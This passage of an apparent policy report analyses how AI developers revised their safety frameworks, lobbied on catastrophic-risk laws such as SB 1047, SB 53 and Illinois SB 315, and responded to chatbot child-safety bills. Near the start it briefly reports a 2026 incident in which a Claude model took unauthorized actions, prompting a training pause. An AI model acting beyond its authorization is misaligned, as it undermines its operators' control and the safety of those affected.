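Version 3.4 also revised the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic met it within months. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

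Doubling the speed is a higher bar than it may seem because yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the speed, they would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined what the company had written about this danger in August. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*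 (Zinner, 2026) noted that Anthropic had assessed its newest released model as not meeting the threshold, though the company called that assessment uncertain.

Before the February revision, a similar threshold would have required security meant to stop state-level thieves, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it couldn't provide it. The revised policy instead requires Anthropic to carry out its security projects, keep its logs, test its models' alignment, and publish reports for outside review.

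Yet Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November it said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had already stopped some training for several weeks after two incidents in July, one of which involved a Claude model taking unauthorized actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

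Anthropic's policy probably didn't require the November delay. Its promise to wait when it is in the lead applies only if no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic paused by choice, nine months after giving up its promise to pause. This makes it harder to argue that the company dropped the promise because it never intended to slow down. It also shows the weakness of the new arrangement, which leaves Anthropic free to choose not to pause.

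It isn't clear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though other news may have contributed, and Amodei couldn't have been sure that investors would approve. Still, the rise is at least as consistent with caution helping to sell Anthropic's products as with the company making a sacrifice. Anthropic was also under pressure from people whose opinion it cares about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally.

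### What the compliance documents add

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI did the same on 28 May 2026. These documents allow a fairly direct test of whether regulatory exposure explains companies' promises. If one document already meets a company's legal duties, the law can't directly explain extra promises in another.

OpenAI (2026) said that its voluntary framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. For example, the voluntary framework requires specific safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no such requirement, although its top two tiers for biological and chemical weapons have nearly the same definitions as High and Critical. The difference is limited, because under the compliance document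 OpenAI also approves continued development only for models whose risk it considers acceptable.

That extra promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI made this judgment under its voluntary framework, which suggests that the framework still matters inside the company.

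Anthropic's outside reviews are a better example. California requires a company only to describe its approach to outside assessment. The European code calls for independent testing of models in many cases, but not for letting outsiders publish their disagreements with a company's overall argument about risk. Anthropic promises such a review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and contains significant redactions. Those conditions apparently didn't yet apply when it gave METR access to its private data. METR then published a partly unwelcome finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Legal duty doesn't explain why Anthropic allowed the review, although a company about to sell shares to the public might also have wanted a respected outsider to confirm that its risks were low.

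Other promises look voluntary but are now largely legal requirements. Anthropic, for example, has a system for anonymous staff reports, on which it updates its board every quarter. It deserves some credit for the idea because it had a similar process before SB 53 existed, but the law would now require most of the system anyway.

The legal documents are also broader than the voluntary ones in some ways, and the law made both companies address dangers they had decided to leave out. OpenAI's legal document covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the danger the company had stopped tracking a year earlier, although OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, which the company left out of its voluntary policy in February. OpenAI's document also uses California's figures for severe harm, which are far below those in its voluntary framework,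 and contains no competitor clause.

One weakness of this test is that keeping the two documents separate makes extra promises less risky. SB 53's fines probably don't apply to promises in the voluntary document, though a regulator could still treat a broken promise as deceptive. Companies may also promise more than the law requires to influence the next law. The extra provisions therefore rule out existing legal duties as an explanation, but not regulatory exposure in general.

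### Rivalry, law and capability rose together

Between 2024 and 2026, competition became closer, the first binding laws took effect, and models became much more capable. Any of these changes could explain Anthropic's February revision. With closer rivals, Anthropic would have lost more customers by pausing. The new laws set a minimum standard, so the voluntary policy mattered less as a safeguard. Anthropic's models were also nearing thresholds that turned out to be hard to measure.

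Growing model capability may deserve more attention as a reason for these revisions than it usually gets. A promise to pause is easy to make while no model is close to the threshold, and it becomes harder to keep as one approaches. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it added its competitor clause two months later. Google DeepMind's tests had set off early warnings by the time it published version 3.0 of its framework. xAI removed its thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded them, and Anthropic removed one that it could barely show its models had not reached.

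Meta, by contrast, made its framework stricter, although it faced the same American law and many of the same rivals. Its models were further behind, which fits the idea that companies loosen promises when the promises start to constrain them. But Meta also had less to loosen, since its first framework covered only two areas. And models improved so quickly in these years that almost any revision would have come shortly after a model approached a threshold.

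Even if capability did drive the timing, a company could have had a legitimate reason to revise. It might loosen a promise because keeping it has become burdensome, or because it learned from testing real models that the promise was badly written. Anthropic gives the second reason, and its difficulties with biological tests are believable. The revision would come at the same time in either case, so its date isn't evidence for one reason over the other.

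The next revision could be more informative. In its October Roadmap, Anthropic said it planned a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If that policy contains a firm promise to slow down, Anthropic will have made the promise when it has the most to lose by doing so, with rivals close behind and a major threshold already met.

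## Company positions on catastrophic-risk laws

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all let the company relax its safeguards if rivals are careless. A law would reduce the need for these clauses because it would bind the rivals too. So a company that thinks AI could be catastrophic, and says it can't be careful alone, has more reason than most to want binding rules, while a company that uses its framework to prevent legislation can be expected to oppose them.

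A company's support for a catastrophic-risk law means little if the law only requires what the company already does. That support can even be self-interested if the law would make slower rivals adopt the same practices.

These measures differ a lot in how much they require of companies. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the most demanding. SB 53, which he signed a year later, and New York's RAISE Act are mostly transparency laws. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit. The EU's Code of Practice is a way to comply with a law that applies to companies whether or not they sign the code.

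### The companies' records

The table gives each company's own position in ordinary type and the positions of its trade associations in italics. The Future of Life Institute has tracked most of these positions, but not Microsoft's.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Supported | None known | Supported | Signed all of it |
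| OpenAI | Opposed | None on the bill; urged California to align with federal rules | None known at the time; praised it in 2026 | Supported | Signed all of it |
| Google | Opposed; *opposed* | *Opposed* | *Opposed* | *Opposed* | Signed all of it |
| Meta | Opposed; *opposed* | *Opposed* | *Opposed* | *Opposed* | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it in his own name | None known | None known | None known | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
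| Microsoft | Said it had no position; *opposed unless amended* | *Opposed* | None known | None known | Signed all of it |

The California legislature's lists of supporters and opponents do not reliably show companies' positions. In June 2024, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed 19 groups that opposed SB 1047 outright. None of the six AI developers was among them, although Meta wrote to the bill's author that month to criticize it. The list of supporters in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), checked on 9 September, omits Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill the day before.

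The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has many members, so its position is weaker evidence of Google's or Meta's views than a letter from either company would be. Either company might have argued within the association for a softer position. But each could also have stated its disagreement publicly, and neither is known to have endorsed any of the four state bills.

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in their own letters but let their trade associations respond to the later bills. The later bills were milder, so the companies may have cared less. Companies with published frameworks may also have found it awkward to argue publicly against a law that required them.

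### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and undergo outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

According to a press release from his office, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, called SB 1047 a "light touch" measure that codified what the largest companies had already promised. That description was fair for the protocol, which closely resembled a safety framework, but less so for the audits and legal liability, because the companies' earlier pledges had carried no penalties.

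Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee on 23 July that it didn't support the bill as written. It objected that the state could sue a company over its precautions before anything had gone wrong, and that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models would define good practice.

Anthropic instead proposed requiring large developers to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, while letting each developer decide what its protocol contained. If a company's poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

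This proposal would have weakened the bill in some ways, since it removed most of the state's power to act before a disaster. Anthropic also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents. But Anthropic accepted some liability for other people's misuse, the part of the bill that one of its sponsors thought worried technology companies most, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

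Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's proposed changes, including dropping the new agency and most of the power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it wasn't certain. It still worried about the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) counted Anthropic as a supporter, although Anthropic didn't ask Newsom in that letter to sign the bill.

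Yew and Judge quote Amodei about not legislating "too prescriptively, too early" from this letter. In the next sentence, Amodei argued that the field's immaturity was also a reason to push companies to invest in safety science, and he then credited SB 1047 with doing so. The full passage supports Yew and Judge's theory of how companies delay regulation much less than the quotation alone does.

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risk of biological or nuclear weapons is a matter of national security. He also warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. He suggested that states work on issues such as hiring bias and deepfakes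 instead.

Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board, though not to the safety duties themselves. The Future of Life Institute lists outside evaluations and incident reporting among what OpenAI opposed, but Kwon mentioned neither in his letter.

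National security is a reasonable ground for preferring federal law. Amodei agreed that the federal government might be the best regulator in theory, but wrote that Congress probably wouldn't act in time. Congress was still considering proposals in late 2026, so in practice OpenAI's preference for federal law meant no binding American law on these risks for the time being.

OpenAI's opposition to the bill is a problem for mission belief as an explanation. Its founders had worried about catastrophe much as Anthropic's had, and it already had a framework, so the protocol requirement would have burdened it less than Meta, Microsoft or xAI. It is also harder to explain Anthropic's support as a way to burden slower rivals, because OpenAI and Google could have gained from that too, yet both opposed the bill.

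Google wrote that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation, The Markup reported. Meta also argued that developers would be reluctant to release open models if the law held them responsible for what other people did with the code. Meta was giving away its main models at the time, so its business strategy is enough to explain this position, whatever its leaders believed.

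In September, CCIA (2024) and other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying it addressed threats that "in no way appear to be imminent". Google is a member of CCIA, and Google's laboratory had published a framework for such threats four months earlier. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a company can prepare for a distant danger, but they gave Newsom opposite impressions of how urgently he should act.

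Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk backed the bill in a post on X on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call" and citing the risk to the public. xAI had no framework yet, so Musk was in principle accepting a new burden for his company. But the post required almost no sacrifice from him, and he was suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill. xAI has no known position on the later state bills.

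Microsoft mostly stayed out of the debate. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, it said it had taken no position, preferred federal legislation, and would keep working with Wiener. The Markup reported that Microsoft did send lawmakers a lengthy letter about the bill. The Business Software Alliance, which Microsoft belongs to, opposed SB 1047 unless legislators amended it, and later opposed SB 53 outright. This is roughly what we would expect from a company with no founding mission about AI and no open-weight strategy to defend.

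### Support for the milder laws

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but it omits the shared liability. It gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had requested, but they must report imminent threats to life within 24 hours.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. Legislators had made their last amendments three days earlier. According to CSIS, they had added a requirement for outside audits in July but left it out of the final text.

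A year before it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic warned Newsom that under transparency rules alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 adds fines but leaves most of this problem unsolved. The endorsement is decent evidence that Anthropic preferred some law to none, but not that it would accept large new costs.

OpenAI took no public position on California's SB 53. In a 2025 letter, it urged Governor Newsom to align the state with federal and international rules instead of adding requirements. TechNet, an association that represents Google, objected that the bill's disclosures could reveal trade secrets or expose weaknesses in companies' security.

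In New York, too, the main provision removed was a requirement for outside audits. The RAISE Act originally included it, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 did not. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the change to months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Meta opposed the bill through the groups CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance.

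On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill while it was in the legislature, the Daily Herald reported. CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that certified auditors and agreed auditing methods didn't exist yet.

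This argument has some force, though the NYU center considers it weak. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes a similar point about OpenAI's own federal plan, which also depends on certified assessors who don't yet exist. Requiring developers to hire auditors may be the quickest way to get some, though early audits could be superficial.

Support for Illinois's SB 315 is more informative than support for California's SB 53, because an auditor may find problems that a company would rather keep private. OpenAI's support is especially informative because the company had opposed SB 1047 and stayed neutral on SB 53. Still, by 2026 OpenAI already had to comply with California's law and the EU's, so Illinois mainly added the audits. OpenAI had more to lose from SB 1047 in 2024, when no American state had such a law.

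### The European code

Four of the six companies signed the whole EU code, but signing doesn't necessarily mean they wanted the underlying law. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google, and Meta lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models while Europe was writing the AI Act, and Meta also asked for exemptions for open-source systems.

Meta refused to sign the code, giving up a recognized way to show that it complied with the Act. It said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act's requirements, so its refusal was consistent with its earlier lobbying.

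xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. So a company with one of the weakest frameworks accepted the chapter about catastrophes and rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency, which affected how it was already building and selling its models. Regulatory exposure explains that choice better than Musk's beliefs do, although the two point the same way on the safety chapter.

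### Preemption and election spending

Companies can also influence state laws by asking Congress to override, or preempt, them. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta argued for national rules in place of separate state ones. Anthropic opposed preemption that year, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Congress eventually dropped the moratorium from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

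When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the federal government was the best place to address frontier safety. Amodei had made nearly the same point in his 2024 letter to Newsom, although the Future of Life Institute says that the statement departed from Anthropic's earlier position. Anthropic seems to have objected mainly to removing state laws before a federal law could replace them.

The companies and their leaders have also spent money on elections. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Although large for a political donation, this was less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the second quarter of 2026.

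Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, helped found a much larger opposing group, Leading the Future, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025, and by May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million. It opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release and liability requirements, and supports candidates who want a single national framework. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

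Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company doesn't directly fund any super PACs, the committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. That distinction matters because Brockman can have political views that his employer doesn't share. But he is one of the most powerful people at OpenAI, and the group opposes some measures that OpenAI publicly supports. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI proposed mandatory government testing before release and liability for severe harms.

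Meta's political spending was more open than Brockman's, and because the money was the company's own, there is little doubt about whose interests it represents. In 2025, Meta set up one committee for state races in California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states. Both support candidates who are friendly to the AI industry.

### The federal proposals of 2026

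On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. It called its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress turns them into a national standard that then overrides the state laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) says states should copy published frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and against trying to manage national security risks themselves.

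OpenAI's support for the Illinois legislation was a smaller change of position than it might seem. The company opposed a state law in 2024 because it wanted a federal one, and in 2026 it supported state laws that resembled each other because they could lead to a federal one. The change still matters because companies now have to follow those state laws while Congress decides whether to pass a federal law.

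OpenAI's plan would require the government's AI testing center to evaluate the most capable models before release, but the center couldn't block a model. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology also worries that Congress could override state laws immediately while officials might need years to develop the tests, leaving a period with no working state or federal rules.

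Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a stricter one, modeled on aviation regulation. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, which goes well beyond anything in SB 53. Anthropic had recently stopped promising to do the same with its own models.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators wouldn't need a license. Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

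They also objected that Anthropic's bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. This may have been a drafting error, but a company that had campaigned against preemption could have been expected to check that clause carefully. The leaked bill is arguably better evidence of Anthropic's aims than its June plan, because it was the text the company was asking legislators to consider. Anthropic may also have weakened the bill because it thought Congress wouldn't pass anything stronger.

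Amodei returned to favoring stricter rules in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had supported his September call for a slowdown, but supporting a slowdown in general commits a company to less than supporting a particular law.

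David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He meant that the leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Parts of the plan would have that effect, since a large company can afford outside tests and resident evaluators more easily than a small one.

The waiting period is harder to explain that way. It would slow whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals up to three months to catch up. Amodei proposed it the same month Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for automated research, so Anthropic would probably have been among the first to wait.

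## Company opposition to rules on present harms

Laws on catastrophic risk mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, while rules on present harms more often require them to change products they already sell, for example by ending a teenager's conversation with a chatbot after an hour. The six companies' responses to rules on present harms have ranged from endorsements to lawsuits.

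### A scale of opposition

| Level | What the company does about a rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | Supports it publicly |
| 1 | Takes no public position |
| 2 | Seeks amendments, or promotes a narrower rule |
| 3 | Opposes it, directly or through a trade group |
| 4 | Sues to stop it, or funds a campaign against it |

This section rates a company's opposition to each rule separately, because a company can back one bill and fight another. Actions by a company's own executives, lobbyists and lawyers count separately from those of its trade groups. Paying dues to a group that buys advertisements doesn't count as funding a campaign. Election spending by Meta and by OpenAI's president doesn't count either, because it supports candidates rather than opposing a particular rule.

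Silence is the hardest level to interpret. A company may say nothing because it accepts a rule, because a trade group is already making its case, or because the rule would cost it almost nothing.

The scale also measures how openly a company resists, which can differ from how much it achieves. For example, a failed lawsuit may have less effect than a quiet amendment that exempts a company's main product.

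### Two chatbot bills in California

In September 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. SB 243 required suicide protocols and reminders for minors. AB 1064, which was much stricter, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges.

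AB 1064 resembled a safety framework in that it would have required a company to keep a product away from some users until the company had dealt with a known danger. But a company judges its own safeguards under a framework, whereas under AB 1064 a court could have disagreed with the company's judgment.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reported that AB 1064 was opposed by three trade groups, TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, and by the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups led by Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. The four reported spending just under $500,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. Two of the bill's supporters, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California, reported about $96,000. All six groups probably spent some of this on other bills, so the figures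 mainly show which side had more money. Newsday reported that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's AI measures.

OpenAI's own lobbyists actively opposed AB 1064 rather than leaving the work to trade groups, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. That opposition puts the company at level 3 on the bill.

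The industry had more success changing SB 243. Legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits, delayed some duties, and exempted video games and smart speakers. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics then withdrew its support, warning that the weakened bill could make parents think their children were protected when they weren't. Around the same time, legislators also dropped third-party audits from SB 53, the state's catastrophic-risk law.

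In October, Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He said AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally keep minors from using these products at all. Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that the trade groups had made much the same argument.

Newsom had a point, because "foreseeably capable" is a demanding standard and it is hard to promise that a language model will never do something harmful. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, wanted a demanding standard because she believed companies should offer these chatbots to children only if they are safe by design. They therefore disagreed about who should bear the burden while nobody can build a reliably safe chatbot. AB 1064 would have placed it on companies and on the teenagers who would lose a useful tool, whereas the veto left more of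 it on the teenagers whom chatbots harm.

### What a trade group's position shows

TechNet thanked Newsom for the veto. Its members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, Lima-Strong reported, and it also represents Google. Four of the six companies therefore help fund TechNet, but its statement doesn't show which of them wanted the veto.

Companies' positions on SB 243 are even harder to infer from those of their trade groups, because the groups disagreed. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress first opposed the bill, then supported it as the milder alternative, while TechNet continued to oppose it. Google has ties to all three groups, and Meta to at least TechNet and CCIA, so attributing each group's position to its members would mean that both companies supported and opposed the bill.

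A group may also take a position because one member cares strongly about it and the others don't mind. Of the six companies, only Google sells smart speakers, so it had more reason than the others to want them exempted. But Lima-Strong doesn't report who asked for the exemption, and Amazon and Apple, which help fund the Chamber of Progress, sell smart speakers too.

Membership in a trade group is still some evidence that a company shares the group's position, because a company that disagrees can say so, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53, which TechNet had objected to. But companies have less reason to disagree publicly over a bill that hardly affects them, so their silence on such a bill is only weak evidence that they support the group's position.

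### OpenAI's move from opposition to support

Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group that had co-sponsored AB 1064, responded to the veto by planning a ballot measure for November 2026. OpenAI planned a competing one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense's contained new bans on children's use of certain AI systems. Under both proposals, the measure with more votes would win.

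OpenAI's measure could therefore have defeated the stricter one even if most voters had approved both. Promoting a narrower rule is level 2 on the scale, but promoting this measure comes close to campaigning to stop the stricter one.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the combined text, the merged proposal would have required companies to use age-checking technology, give parents controls, and prevent chatbots from creating emotional dependency in children or simulating romance with them. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children. These terms went well beyond SB 243, so OpenAI had moved some way toward Common Sense Media's position.

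Other advocates objected to the terms and to OpenAI's part in setting them. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, said the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families had by then sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. LAist reported that changing the measure later would have required a two-thirds vote of the legislature, making the rules hard to strengthen as the technology changed.

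By 12 February, OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the measure. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision that day in a joint statement with Encode. In March, EPIC and others were still asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully.

The ideas reappeared in a new bill, SB 1119. The version that legislators considered in July limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours per day, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). It also required companies to assess the risks to children, undergo yearly independent audits, and notify parents within 12 hours if a child with a linked account appeared to be at substantial risk. Children who suffered actual harm could sue. A coalition of trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and TechNet separately complained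 that it overlapped with SB 243.

Legislators amended the bill on 28 August and passed it three days later. One change narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relied on Politico's reporting. Altman had reportedly tried to speak to the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the changes.

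OpenAI endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) lists the parts the company strongly supported, including age checks, independent audits and limits on targeted advertising. O'Leary also praised legislators for trying to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory. The July version of the bill would have switched memory off for children unless a parent agreed.

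The final bill also suited OpenAI better on advertising, which the company had started selling that year. The July version would have required companies to prevent chatbots from facilitating product advertisements during chats with children. Gizmodo reported that the bill that passed allows "age-appropriate contextual advertising" if the company labels it.

Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on suicide (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Opposing a law with that name would have been very awkward for OpenAI. The Senate had also passed an earlier version by 39 votes to none, so opposition probably wouldn't have stopped it.

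OpenAI had also launched a teenage version of ChatGPT, with parental controls and automatic protections, 13 days before it endorsed the bill. The law therefore required some of what OpenAI had just started doing, much as SB 53 required some of what Anthropic was already doing.

Still, OpenAI accepted audits and some liability to families, and praised both when it didn't need to. Its record on child-safety rules is better than blanket opposition. It opposed a rule that might have kept teenagers from using its product, but supported one that let it keep them as users under supervision.

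### Google and the state bills of 2026

The same issue came up in many other states. In March 2026, Oregon's legislature passed SB 1546, and six other states considered bills that closely resembled it. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared these bills and found three main differences from Oregon's:

- Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service. Georgia's was the exception.
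- All six limited when victims could sue, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general.
- Each worded the extra duties for children carefully. In Hawaii, a company needed "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

The exemption for chatbots inside other services could greatly benefit Meta, whose chatbot is part of its social apps, and Google, which has put Gemini into its search engine and office software. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain much less, because people mostly use ChatGPT and Claude as separate products. A law with this exemption could regulate a teenager's conversation with ChatGPT but not a similar conversation inside Instagram.

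Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing on 18 March. The company didn't answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in shaping the bills. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said technology lobbyists commonly give legislators complete bills and then use other groups to make it look as if the bills have local support.

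Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress gave a more innocent explanation. He said he hadn't seen a model bill, but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted when it worked with legislators on individual provisions. That could produce similar wording in several states even if the bills had no common author, though Google would still have influenced it.

Google's support for these bills fits level 2 better than level 0, the literal rating, because the bills were narrower than the law Oregon's legislature had just passed, and at least one of the differences would help Google. Transformer's evidence that Google supported the bills is stronger than its evidence about who wrote the exemptions.

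Google and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, didn't fully agree about the Hawaii bill. The group worried that the bill's language about minors could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data.

None of the six bills had become law when Transformer reported on them in March. The Hawaii and Georgia bills had passed their state senates, Arizona's had passed the house, and Nebraska's seemed likely to die in committee. Colorado's had the most momentum, though its hearing had been postponed, and one source said legislators might remove the exemptions.

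Google's plan for federal law, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, calls for disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient, a ban on gamified rewards for minors, and a protocol for questions about self-harm. It proposes a new regulator for the severe risks of frontier models but would leave more familiar harms largely to existing law, a division that Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticized. The proposals on minors are a partial exception, but they would require less than California's SB 1119.

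### The GUARD Act

The strictest chatbot bill in Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18, regardless of any safeguards. It would also require companies to verify the ages of all chatbot users, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Companies whose chatbots encouraged suicide or exposed minors to sexual content could face criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offense, according to the law firm Covington.

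The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously at the end of April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Senator Hawley said it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (Fox News, *Hawley champions GUARD Act*). This remark isn't enough to place a company on the scale, because Hawley had an interest in making his opponents sound powerful and "industry" could mean any of the six companies or none of them.

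The committee's vote sent the GUARD Act to the full Senate, where Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had proposed a milder alternative, the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to offer family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* later described a clash between Senate proposals on children's safety and a House package that several senators called "toothless". A company that wanted to avoid the GUARD Act could have supported one of the milder bills and still truthfully said it favored federal protection for children.

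### xAI's lawsuits

xAI is the only one of the six companies known to have sued over these rules. Its first suit, which it filed in late 2025, concerned California's AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. It is at the edge of what counts as a present-harm rule, since it doesn't ban any harmful conduct, but it gives artists and others a way to learn whether a company may have used their work.

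xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and to speak against its will, in violation of the First. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, described the law as modest on its face and noted that the state hadn't yet enforced it.

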